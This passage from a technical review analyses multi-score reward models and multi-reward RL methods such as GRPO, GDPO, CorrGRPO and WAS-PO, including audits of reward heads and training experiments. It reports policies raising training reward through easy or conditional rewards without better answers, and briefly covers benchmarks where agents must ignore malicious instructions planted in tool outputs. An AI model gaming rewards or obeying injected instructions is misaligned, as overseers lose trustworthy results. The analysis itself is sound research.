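- Judging one criterion at a time was better for one model on long answers to questions, by 5.3 points, and for another on HelpSteer2, by 4.5 points.

Only the two gains on learners' essays remained statistically significant after the main correction for 27 comparisons. Depending on the model, between 12 and 24% of individual verdicts changed when the method was used, which was more than repeating the same request would explain. But the changes didn't consistently bring the verdicts closer to the human labels.

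These results don't contradict Sunkavalli's, because Rao and Callison-Burch measured accuracy and not the correlation between criteria. A judge can become better at separating two qualities without matching more labels, especially if the labels contain halo themselves. In HelpSteer2, a judge that disagreed with the annotators' overlapping scores would lose accuracy even where it was right. (The one clear difference on HelpSteer2 nevertheless favoured separate requests.)

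*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* argues that asking for several criteria amplifies a judge's biases. Sunkavalli's test supports this for the halo effect when the judge scores all criteria in one call, but Rao and Callison-Burch found no general loss of accuracy from scoring them together. With their three models, separate requests cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, despite almost five times as many requests. If a reward vector needs separate dimensions, the extra cost seems justified, because separate requests may halve the halo effect.

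### What a correlation can settle

Suppose ratings for correctness and style correlate at 0.6. The raters may be accurate and the two qualities may really correlate at 0.6 in these responses, or the qualities may be unrelated and the rater's overall impression may supply 60% of the variance in each score. Both explanations give the same correlation matrix, and so the same count of dimensions calculated from it. Collecting more ratings in the same way would measure the correlation more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

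Telling the cases apart requires changing the responses or the rating procedure. If an editor inserts a factual error into a well-written response without changing its style, accurate raters will lower only the correctness score, while raters influenced by the halo effect will tend to lower the style score too. Changing the procedure also helps, for example by having a different rater score each quality and correcting for unreliability. Formal tests of discriminant validity, which check whether scores with different names measure different things, use comparisons like these.

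Whatever its cause, a correlation between two ratings limits what a reward model can learn from them. In HelpSteer2, the means, standard deviations and correlation of helpfulness and correctness imply that the average squared difference between the two scores is 0.19. If the final scores are whole numbers, as on the rating scale, any difference is at least 1, so at least 80% of the responses have identical scores on both. At most about 4,100 of the 21,362 responses show any difference between helpfulness and correctness, and some of those differences are annotators' errors.

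## What audits of trained reward models show

Overlapping ratings make it harder for a reward model to learn separate scores, but they don't show what any particular model has learned. To find out, researchers have examined models' scores, their internal features and the weights that connect the two. Most of these audits support conclusions weaker than the claim that the named dimensions are separate.

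### How features turn into correlated scores

Many reward models compute their named scores the way ArmoRM does, as weighted sums of one list of features $h$. Each named dimension has a linear "head" with its own weights $w_k$, which gives the score $r_k = w_k^\top h + b_k$. If $\mu$ is the average of the features and $C$ is their covariance matrix, the covariance of two scores is

$$\text{Cov}(r_j, r_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[w_j^\top (h-\mu)(h-\mu)^\top w_k\right] = w_j^\top C\, w_k.$$

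The constants $b_k$ drop out. Collecting every pair gives the matrix $W C W^\top$ mentioned earlier, where each row of $W$ contains one head's weights.

It is tempting to check for collapse by comparing the heads' weights, but the formula shows why this can fail. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 9 and 1. The helpfulness head adds them, with weights (1, 1), and the safety head subtracts the second from the first, with weights (1, −1). These weights are orthogonal, yet

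$$W C W^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 8 \\ 8 & 10 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the scores correlate at 8/10 = 0.8. Both heads rely on the first feature, and that feature varies most. The reverse can happen too. With the same features, heads with weights (1, 3) and (−1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but their scores are uncorrelated. Cosines between heads are guaranteed to match the correlations between scores only if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

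Training can also make scores more correlated than the ratings they are trained to predict. Suppose a helpfulness rating is $g + a$ and a correctness rating is $g + b$, where $g$, $a$ and $b$ are independent and have equal variances. The ratings correlate at 0.5. If the features reveal $g$ but carry no information about $a$ or $b$, the best prediction of both ratings is $g$, so the two heads give perfectly correlated scores. This seems a real risk for helpfulness and correctness, because the difference between them is probably harder to detect than general quality.

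### Decoding a quality and scoring it

Claims that a reward model "captures" correctness can mean quite different things. Suppose the features include correctness $c$ and length $\ell$, which are independent. Three possible correctness heads would give these results:

| What the correctness head computes | Can a new classifier decode correctness from the features? | Does the head respond to correctness? | Does it respond to nothing else? |
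|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell$ | Yes | No | No |
| $c + \ell$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| $c$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A classifier trained on the features would do equally well in all three cases, but the developer can control $c$ separately only if a head computes $c$ and nothing else.

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether six properties of a response can be decoded from a reward model's features. Their benchmark, MRMBench, has one task for each property: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgments, and the rest come from HelpSteer. For each task, they kept the reward model fixed and trained a linear classifier on its final features, using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses. The easy version of the benchmark has two classes per task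 and the hard version has three.

GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the highest average on the easy version among the models in the main comparison, at 79.6%. The baseline chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 75.2%. (One sentence in the paper describes the baselines as trained reward models, but the comparison makes sense only if they are not.) Much of the difference came from harmlessness, where accuracy rose from 80.4% to 90.9%. Accuracy on correctness rose from 69.4% to 72.6%.

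Some of the high accuracies probably mean very little. Five reward models of different sizes all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. Most likely, about 91% of the test responses had the same label and the classifiers gave that label to nearly everything. If so, the chat models, at 85 to 89%, scored below the baseline of always guessing the most common label. An audit of this kind should report that baseline next to every result.

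Huo and colleagues also found that no reward model ranked high on all six tasks, and that for every dimension, MRMBench accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the quality of policies trained on the reward models. The correlations come from ten reward models, one for each combination of two base models and five amounts of training data. More data and a larger base model probably improved every dimension at once, so the correlations don't establish that higher accuracy on correctness, for example, leads to more correct policies.

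Huo and colleagues tried to find out which dimensions a reward depends on by clustering the features of labelled responses for each dimension and measuring how far a new response's features were from each cluster's centre. They call this inference-time probing, and take a small distance to mean that the reward relies on that dimension. I don't think this follows, because the calculation never uses the weights of the reward head. If someone reversed the sign of every weight, the model would prefer the responses it used to reject, but the distances would stay the same.

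The distances do seem useful for spotting unusual responses. While training with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO, Huo and colleagues discarded any response that was too far from every cluster. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons with the starting model, against 57.3% when they kept every response and 54.3% when they discarded the same number at random. This may be because reward scores are less reliable for responses unlike the labelled ones.

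### Correctness and verbosity in Nemotron

An auditor can test a named head directly by changing one quality of a response and seeing which scores change. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides a benchmark for this. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both a right and a wrong response, which avoids differences caused by using a stronger model for one of them. GPT-4o then produced three versions of each: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings and other formatting.

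One audit plotted the correctness and verbosity scores that Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a large multi-score model from NVIDIA, gave to concise and detailed plain-text versions of right and wrong answers. If the two scoring heads were well separated, right answers would get high correctness scores at any length, and detailed answers would get high verbosity scores whether right or wrong. The correctness scores separated right from wrong answers only for safety prompts. In mathematics and code, right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

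The benchmark accuracies are consistent with this. Nemotron scored the right response higher 87.5% of the time on safety, but only 59.8% on mathematics and 59.4% on code, where guessing would give 50%. The safety cases were also easier, because the right and wrong responses differed by far more than a subtle error. For a dangerous request, the right response was a refusal and the wrong one contained harmful instructions from an uncensored model.

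The overlap shows that Nemotron's correctness head responded only weakly to errors in mathematics and code. Liu and colleagues conclude that Nemotron separated correctness poorly from other factors in these domains, but a head can miss errors without responding to length instead. To show entanglement, they would have needed to report how the correctness score changed when only the length changed. The code problems were also a poor test of verbosity, because correct answers averaged 503 tokens in the concise version and 628 in the detailed one, compared with 40 and 351 in open-ended chat.

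These results describe a model from 2024. For mathematics and code, developers can now avoid the problem by comparing final answers or running tests, as in several of the training recipes above. The problem remains relevant for open-ended responses, which no program can check.

### Separating style from substance by joint training

A 2025 reward model by Zhang and colleagues did much better on the same benchmark. It has two linear heads on shared features. One learns a single overall score from people's choices between responses, using the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other learns the five HelpSteer2 scores by regression. Training updates the shared features too, so each task affects what the other can use. With Mistral-7B as the base model and 40,000 preference pairs, the model scored 64.4% on RM-Bench using the average of the five scores, compared with 52.0% for a model trained only on the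 attribute ratings.

Zhang and colleagues argue that style scores mislead the aggregate in models trained only on ratings. If two responses have the same style, their complexity and verbosity scores should be nearly equal, and the other scores should decide which one wins. In their rating-only model, the style scores often differed anyway. The variances of the five score differences in these comparisons add up to 4.96, and complexity and verbosity account for 37% of that. After joint training their share is 10% of a total of 1.90. (These shares ignore the covariances between heads.)

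Their results also allow a sharper test of each head. RM-Bench's "easy" comparisons give the right response the more elaborate style, and its "hard" comparisons give that style to the wrong response. Half the sum of a head's average score differences in the two cases is the effect of being right, and half the gap between them is the effect of style. In the rating-only model, the right response's correctness score was 0.32 lower in the easy comparisons and 0.32 higher in the hard ones. The effect of being right is therefore zero, and an elaborate style lowers the score by 0.32. The same calculation for every head, with the effect of being right taken from comparisons with equal styles, gives:

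| Head | Ratings only: effect of being right | Effect of elaborate style | Joint training: effect of being right | Effect of elaborate style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.08 | −0.19 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Correctness | 0.00 | −0.32 | 0.43 | −0.01 |
| Coherence | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Complexity | 0.17 | 0.73 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Verbosity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.32 |

Before joint training, the correctness head responded on average to style and not to correctness, and the verbosity head responded to neither. After joint training, the correctness head responded to whether the answer was right and hardly at all to style, while the complexity and verbosity heads responded to style and hardly at all to correctness. This is the best evidence in these audits that a trained model can keep named dimensions separate.

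Oddly, the verbosity head gives longer responses lower scores. Zhang and colleagues may have reversed its sign so that brevity counts as good, but they don't explain the result. The averages also combine all four subject areas, and a third of RM-Bench's examples concern safety, so the correctness head could still be weak in mathematics and code. The helpfulness and correctness heads respond equally to whether an answer is right, and the table doesn't rule out that they have collapsed into one dimension.

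The theory behind joint training concerns a different question. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average attribute score $r_m$ has a lower bound that rises with the overall score $r_s$:

$$r_m \geq c\, r_s - \varepsilon.$$

The bound assumes that the attribute ratings, taken together, don't correlate negatively with the overall preference, which is reasonable. But it would also hold if all five heads were copies of the overall score, so it can't show that the heads are separate. It also doesn't guarantee that the response with the higher overall score has the higher attribute average, because a higher overall score raises only the minimum that average can take.

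In another experiment, policies were trained on either an ordinary single-score model or the joint model's overall score, and their responses were scored with the joint model's attribute heads. Training on the single-score model raised only complexity and verbosity, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. Training on the joint model's overall score raised all five. This suggests that the joint model's overall score relies less on style, although the attribute heads share their features with the score the policy was trained to raise.

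### Which parts of the network produce the score

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared the internal workings of ArmoRM with those of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which gives a single score. Each model has 32 layers, and each layer adds the outputs of two components to the features. The final features are the sum of these 64 outputs and the initial input, so the reward splits exactly into one contribution from each. Nadaf computed these contributions for RewardBench pairs in four categories (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity) and identified the ten components that contributed most in each category.

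Overlap here means the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 in Skywork, so any two categories shared nine or ten of their top ten components. In ArmoRM it ranged from 0.43 to 0.67, or six to eight shared components. Two random lists of ten would usually share only one or two. Nadaf describes ArmoRM's components as specific to each dimension, but "partly specific" seems more accurate, since the lists share more than half of their components.

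The four categories are also kinds of test example, not named heads. Skywork has no separate heads to compare, and the library averages the weights of all 19 ArmoRM heads by default. The overlaps therefore seem to show that different kinds of comparison use somewhat different parts of ArmoRM. They don't show whether its helpfulness and safety heads score the same response differently.

A component's contribution may not reflect how much the score depends on it. For one response pair in each of three categories, Nadaf replaced each component's output with its output for the other response and measured how much the reward changed. The rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the largest contribution came from the last layer, but the largest effect came from the first. Early outputs pass through every later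 layer, so changing one can alter everything after it. The exact correlations are uncertain with only one pair per category, but they are a good reason not to infer shared causes from shared contributions.

Nadaf also compared the directions that represent the four qualities inside each model. Cosine similarities between pairs of directions ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM. These similarities do not give the correlations between scores, as the two-feature example showed.

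### How much of a score belongs to the prompt

An audit that pools responses to many prompts can also go wrong because much of the variation in reward scores may lie between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured the share that lies between prompts. For six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this share was 0.34 to 0.64 on HelpSteer2. For human helpfulness ratings of the same responses, it was −0.01, effectively zero (the estimate can be slightly negative by chance). On HelpSteer, all 18 released scorers had shares of 0.45 to 0.65, compared with 0.26 for human ratings.

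Bradley–Terry training allows this because it uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for only one prompt changes neither the loss nor the ranking of its responses. But this can't be the whole explanation, because three of the six models, including ArmoRM, were trained by regression on individual ratings, which does penalise such shifts. The helpfulness heads of these three still had shares of 0.34, 0.51 and 0.57.

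Part of the prompt's influence on the scores seems to come through the responses. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the scores still clustered substantially by original prompt. Responses to the same prompt share a topic and vocabulary, which can affect a reward model's scores even when its input doesn't include that prompt.

As the earlier examples of centring showed, pooling prompts can create a correlation or hide one. The between-prompt share determines how much this matters. If a share $s$ of the variance in each of two scores lies between prompts, their pooled correlation is

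$$\rho_{\text{pooled}} = s\,\rho_{\text{between}} + (1-s)\,\rho_{\text{within}}.$$

Suppose two heads each have 51% of their score variance between prompts, as ArmoRM's helpfulness head does. If their average scores per prompt are perfectly correlated but their scores within each prompt are unrelated, the pooled correlation is 0.51. If the averages are unrelated but the differences within each prompt are identical, it is 0.49. GRPO compares responses only within a prompt, so the first pair of heads gives it two signals and the second pair only one, even though their pooled correlations are almost the same.

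Correlations between prompt averages can also mislead. On HelpSteer2, the models' average scores correlated with the average human ratings at 0.36 to 0.55. Both averages for a prompt came from the same two responses, so a good response raised both. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took the model's score from one response and the human rating from the other, the correlations were within 0.08 of zero. This means that which prompts the models scored highly had almost no relation to which ones people rated highly.

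The same problem may affect MRMBench, because its classifiers learn from responses to many prompts. About a quarter of the variance in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings lies between prompts, so a classifier could predict some labels from the topic alone. Comparing responses to the same prompt would remove that shortcut.

A large prompt component can be useful. GRPO subtracts it, but a developer who uses a reward model to choose training data must compare responses to different prompts. On HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top-scoring 30% of responses, with and without first subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score. Subtracting it lowered the average human rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six models. HelpSteer's ratings differ between prompts, and the raw scores reflected some of that difference.

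ArmoRM's gate, which weights the heads differently for each prompt, makes the prompt component even larger. On HelpSteer2, the between-prompt share was 0.81 for the combined score and 0.51 for the helpfulness head.

Even among responses to the same prompt, the five HelpSteer2 ratings together explained only 31 to 42% of the variance in each model's reward. Errors in the human ratings must account for some of the rest, but the models may also respond to qualities that the ratings don't cover.

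### Using the spread of scores to set weights

Audits can also inform how much weight each score gets. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, studied ten safety rules, such as respecting privacy and avoiding toxic language. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored every response from 0 to 1 on each rule, for about 70,000 pairs in which people had chosen the safer or better response. For each rule, Li and colleagues calculated how often its score was higher for the preferred response, and the entropy of its scores,

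$$H = -\sum_z p(z) \ln p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the share of responses with score $z$. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same score and highest if all scores are equally common.

Rules with higher entropy were less accurate. The correlation between entropy and accuracy across the ten rules was −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on the two combined. An extended version, *ENCORE* (2025), reports similar results with a smaller judge (−0.94) and with 20 rules (−0.89). Li and colleagues therefore give each rule a weight proportional to $e^{-H/2}$. For two rules with entropies of 1 and 2, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38.

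They support this with an argument about learned weights. If a developer trained the weights on people's choices, the gradient for rule $k$ would be

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \sum_i D_i \left[\phi_k(y_A^{(i)}) - \phi_k(y_B^{(i)})\right],$$

where $\phi_k$ is the rule's score, $y_A^{(i)}$ and $y_B^{(i)}$ are the two responses in pair $i$, and $D_i$ measures how the loss changes with the difference in total reward. If the rule's scores have nothing to do with people's choices, the terms cancel on average and a weight that starts near zero stays there.

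That part is sound, but the proof then wrongly assumes that a rule with maximum entropy guesses at random. Suppose a rule gives the preferred and rejected responses scores of 0.5 and 0.25 in one pair, and 1 and 0.75 in another. All four scores are equally common, so the entropy is as high as four values allow, yet the rule is right both times. Entropy describes how scores are spread over all responses, while accuracy depends on which response in each pair scores higher.

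The correlation probably has a more ordinary cause. The rule that stood out for its high entropy says that a response should condemn violence. Most responses have no reason to mention violence, so the judge has no clear basis for a score. High entropy may therefore indicate that a rule often doesn't apply. That would be useful to know, but the pattern might not carry over to qualities such as helpfulness, which vary from response to response.

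Li and colleagues tested the weights on RewardBench's safety tasks, using the same multi-score model throughout:

| Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Entropy-based | 88.5% |
| Trained gating network | 86.0% |
| Equal | 85.5% |
| Random | 84.2% |

Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. No other task changed by more than two points.

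A second base model also seemed to benefit, with 83.1% against 77.7% for equal weights, but that result is doubtful. In the extended version, this model's accuracies on the five tasks are identical to those of another experiment, which averaged only the five lowest-entropy rules on the first base model and has a reported overall accuracy of 87.3%. At least one entry must be wrong, because the same five accuracies can't average to both 83.1% and 87.3% over the same tasks.

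Entropy-based weights do nothing about collapse, since two copies of a low-entropy rule would both get a high weight.

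## What training experiments show

Overlap between scores matters only if it affects the model trained on them. Several groups have trained the same model with different ways of combining the rewards and compared the results. Most of these comparisons change more than one thing at once, and a higher training reward hasn't always led to better answers to new prompts.

### Normalising each reward separately

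Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three tasks. The first was tool calling, in which the model answers a request by naming a software function and filling in its arguments. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four responses per prompt and five runs per method. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The table shows average results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark.

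| Model | Training method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures. Liu and colleagues attribute this to GDPO's ability to distinguish more finely between responses. But the correctness reward had a range six times as wide as the format reward's, so normalising them separately also gave format more influence. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

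Differences in ranking can't explain the 0%, because both versions of GRPO rank the responses to a prompt identically. The model must have failed to learn the format because of how much each prompt counted in training. When four responses are equally correct, only their format rewards differ, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that small difference into a full-sized advantage. Without the division, prompts on which correctness varies probably dominate training.

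In the mathematics experiment both rewards were pass-or-fail, one for the right answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps with 16 responses per prompt. GDPO produced fewer over-long responses than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. It was more accurate in ten of them and tied in one. The largest differences in accuracy were on AIME, a difficult competition for school students:

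| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

All three models lost accuracy on AIME under both methods, so GDPO's achievement here was to give up less accuracy in exchange for brevity.

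GDPO's better control of length follows from the algebra. If 8 of 16 responses are correct and only one is too long, GDPO penalises the extra length about twice as much as a wrong answer, whereas GRPO penalises both equally.

In the smallest model's training curves, the length score was almost perfect within about 100 steps with both methods, while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered, more so with GDPO. After about 400 steps, GRPO's correctness began to fall again, and the longest response in each batch grew sharply even though the average length score stayed near its maximum. GDPO kept improving on both correctness and length. Liu and colleagues attribute GRPO's decline to the information it loses when it normalises the total reward. That is possible, but GDPO also rescales the advantages across the whole batch, and some GDPO runs failed to converge without this step, so part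 of its stability may come from the rescaling.

On programming problems, GDPO's lead over GRPO in pass rate depended on the number of rewards. With two rewards, one for passing tests and one for length, GDPO's pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher on four benchmarks. When Liu and colleagues added a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly equal, though GDPO still produced fewer bugs and fewer over-long answers.

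Jiang and colleagues got a very different result when they used GDPO as a baseline. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 25.8% on five mathematics benchmarks before training and 13.4% after GDPO, although 97.8% of its responses met the length limit. Qwen3-8B-Base also fell, from 33.3% to 14.7%. Without batch rescaling, GDPO reached 38.8% with the 4B model and 45.4% with the 8B model, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found about that step. But on tool calling with a 7-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached 60.1%, while the version without rescaling reached only 44.3%, below the untrained model. Such large swings suggest unstable training or a fault in one of the implementations, so GDPO may not beat GRPO on a new model.

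### Easy rewards and conditional rewards

In the mathematics experiment, the length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward. Liu and colleagues tried to prioritize correctness by keeping its weight at 1 and lowering the length weight. With DeepSeek-R1-7B, length weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. They conclude that a model may keep pursuing the easier reward even when the developer gives it much less weight.

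Part of the reason may lie in the hardest prompts. If all 16 responses to a prompt are wrong, length is the only reward that varies, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the length weight. Any positive weight then pushes equally hard towards short answers. (Liu and colleagues used a sampling method that discards some uninformative groups, which may have removed many of these prompts.)

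To fix this, they gave the length reward only when the answer was also correct. This stopped answers from shortening rapidly early in training, and correctness dipped only slightly at the start. The change raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO, above the 55.4% before training, and from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO. Averaged over all five benchmarks, GDPO gained 1.4 points and GRPO almost nothing.

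The condition also loosened the limit on length. The share of over-long AIME responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO and from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO, so some of the extra accuracy probably came from longer reasoning. But the length weight now controlled response length, and the share of over-long responses rose steadily as Liu and colleagues lowered the weight from 1 to 0.25.

The original problem in this experiment was that an easy reward dominated. A conditional reward is the kind of gate described earlier, and it makes the two rewards more correlated. A correlation matrix would therefore have made the conditional version look worse, even though the developer could control length better after the change.

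Bai and colleagues use a softer version of the same idea. They reduce the length reward when the main task score falls below 0.5. When the rubric score is below 0.5, they also cap the reward model's score at that value, so that fluent writing can't make up for a missed requirement.

### Rescaling by correlation

CorrGRPO sums rewards as GRPO does and changes only the divisor. Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,641 programming problems with seven rewards, then measured how many problems each model solved on the first attempt. On average across four benchmarks, CorrGRPO beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points. The largest model solved 51.5% after CorrGRPO and 47.3% after GRPO, compared with 47.6% before any training. With three other models, average tool-calling scores rose by 1.8 to 2.7 points.

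Some of the largest gains came on tasks where an agent must do what the user asked while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. In AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-3B completed 95% of the tasks that contained no attack, compared with 52% after GRPO, but there were only 21 such tasks, so the difference is 20 against 11. Agent Security Bench gives firmer evidence because it has 400 pairs of cases. Its combined score for usefulness and security rose from 14.9% to 18.1%, from 31.4% to 47.9% and from 57.4% to 58.6% for the three models.

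It is less clear that correlation contributed to these gains. For any given prompt, CorrGRPO can't change which responses training favours, so the gains must come from how much weight each prompt gets or from the overall size of the updates.

In the coding experiment, the most heavily weighted reward is worth at most 0.6, and its standard deviation in a group of eight can't exceed 0.32. If none of the correlations is negative, CorrGRPO's advantages are therefore less than a third as large as GRPO's. Training also penalizes drift from the starting model, and CorrGRPO doesn't change that penalty, so it becomes more than three times as strong relative to the rewards. Hu and colleagues found that the policy's outputs often stayed more varied under CorrGRPO, but a stronger penalty would also have that effect. A GRPO run with a larger penalty would be a fairer comparison.

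Hu and colleagues also added their correction to GDPO, where it multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same number. The average score over the four coding benchmarks fell from 48.9% to 48.2%, and the score on one benchmark fell by 2.4 points. Such a uniform change should make little difference, so these drops give a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. The gain of 0.8 points may therefore be noise, though the gain of 4.2 points is less likely to be.

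### Whitening in LongCat-Flash and GEOMA

Bai and colleagues trained LongCat-Flash with RDPO on a mixture of mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. RDPO improved most over GRPO on open-ended tasks. Arena-Hard scores rose from 82.5% to 89.0% for creative writing and from 65.8% to 76.1% for hard prompts. Results in mathematics and programming were mixed. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, RDPO scored 91.5%, above GRPO's 89.0% but below the model's 92.7% before training.

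This comparison changes three things at once. RDPO normalises each reward separately, as GDPO does, then applies a quantile step and whitens the results. The quantile step sorts the scores for a prompt, compresses the large gaps between them and spreads them over a normal distribution, so that one unusual response can't account for most of the update. Bai and colleagues did not report a GDPO run for the full-sized model, and any of the three changes could have produced the gains.

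On a smaller model from the same family, they did separate the parts:

| Training method | Instruction following (IFEval) | AIME 2024 | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6 | 59.6 | 12.9 | 30.1 | 82.9 |
| GDPO | 78.6 | 58.5 | 14.0 | 24.0 | 83.5 |
| GDPO with quantile step | 81.7 | 59.7 | 12.3 | 27.5 | 85.4 |
| GDPO with whitening | 81.3 | 60.3 | 13.8 | 25.2 | 84.2 |
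| RDPO (both) | 83.6 | 60.4 | 14.4 | 21.5 | 85.4 |

Whitening alone improved on GDPO in five of seven tests, including two further programming benchmarks, tied in one and was slightly worse in one. This is the best evidence for whitening, because nothing else changed. However, the table gives a single score for each test and does not show how much scores vary between runs.

The pattern also fits the theory poorly. The instruction-following prompts had two equally weighted rewards, and the algebra showed that whitening can barely alter the balance in that case. The 2.8-point gain on IFEval must therefore come mainly from how much that task counted relative to the others, or from chance. Writing was the only task with three rewards, so it was the only one where whitening could substantially rebalance them. Yet the small model's creative writing score was lower after RDPO than in any other row,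 although the full-sized model's score improved. Bai and colleagues omit creative writing when they list the small model's gains over GDPO.

*GEOMA*, by Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues, also combines whitening with another change. After decorrelating the rewards, it replaces their sum with a rule that favours balanced responses, such as Nash welfare or SoftMin. Accuracy averaged 1.5% higher than with GDPO across mathematics benchmarks, and token efficiency was 1.5 times as high.

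SoftMin could have produced such a gain without any whitening. *RVPO* (2026) applies it directly to GDPO's normalised rewards $Z_1, \dots, Z_M$ and sets the advantage $A$ so that

$$e^{-kA} = \frac{e^{-kZ_1} + \dots + e^{-kZ_M}}{M}.$$

The constant $k$ sets how much extra weight SoftMin gives to a response's lowest score. Suppose one response has normalised scores of 1 and −1, and another has 0 and 0. GDPO gives both an advantage of 0. With $k = 1$, SoftMin gives the uneven response −0.43 and the balanced one 0, because it gives more weight to the lower score. If both of the uneven response's scores rose by the same small amount, the lower score would account for 88% of the effect and the higher score for 12%. If accuracy is usually the lower score, this weighting alone would push training towards accuracy. To show that whitening also contributes, Gupta and colleagues would need to compare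 SoftMin with and without whitening.

### A higher training reward without better answers

Olaleye and colleagues ran the most carefully documented test of whitening. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on tool calling for 500 steps, with 32 responses per step, and compared GRPO, GDPO and their own whitening method, WAS-PO. The training reward in the table is the weighted total averaged over all steps. Accuracy, from 0 to 1, is measured on 500 prompts the model didn't see in training.

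| Rewards | Seeds | Training reward: GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO | New prompts: GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, format | 7 | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| Accuracy, format, length | 7 | 1.013 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| Accuracy, format, length, structure | 3 | 1.116 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

With three rewards, WAS-PO's training reward was 3.8% higher than GDPO's on average, and it was ahead in all seven seeds. With four rewards, it was 3.9% higher and ahead in all three seeds. Neither gain carried over to new prompts, where WAS-PO's accuracy was 0.008 lower than GDPO's with three rewards, which could easily be chance, and 0.03 lower with four. Olaleye and colleagues recorded the four-reward accuracy for only two seeds, but it was lower in both.

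GDPO's lead over GRPO shrinks in the same way. With four rewards, GDPO's training reward was 13% higher than GRPO's, but its accuracy on new prompts was no better.

The reward design explains some of this. A response earned credit for format, length and structure as soon as its accuracy score rose above zero. With four rewards, WAS-PO increased the share of responses with accuracy scores above zero from 83.3% to 87.1%. About two thirds of its gain in the weighted total came from these three conditional rewards, while average accuracy in training rose by only 0.014. A policy that produces more barely acceptable tool calls would get a higher total without necessarily solving new problems better.

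WAS-PO modifies GDPO by whitening the rewards and normalising them across the batch instead of within each prompt. Olaleye and colleagues ran a control that keeps the batch normalisation but drops the whitening, using two rewards and three seeds. The training rewards were 0.986 for GDPO, 0.965 for the control and 0.972 for WAS-PO. Repeating a run with the same seed changed the result by about 0.006, so whitening made little measurable difference, and the batch normalisation probably caused the drop from GDPO's reward. They didn't run the control with three or four rewards, where WAS-PO had gained.

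Whitening failed badly in their mathematics experiment. They trained the same model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with a weight of 1.0 for accuracy and 0.3 for format. A response earned the format reward only if it was also correct, and almost every correct response was well formatted, so the two rewards correlated at about 0.98. As the sign-reversal formula predicts, WAS-PO gave the largest advantages to correct answers in the wrong format. The average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.28 at step 50 and 0.13 at step 500. With GDPO, it rose to 0.86.

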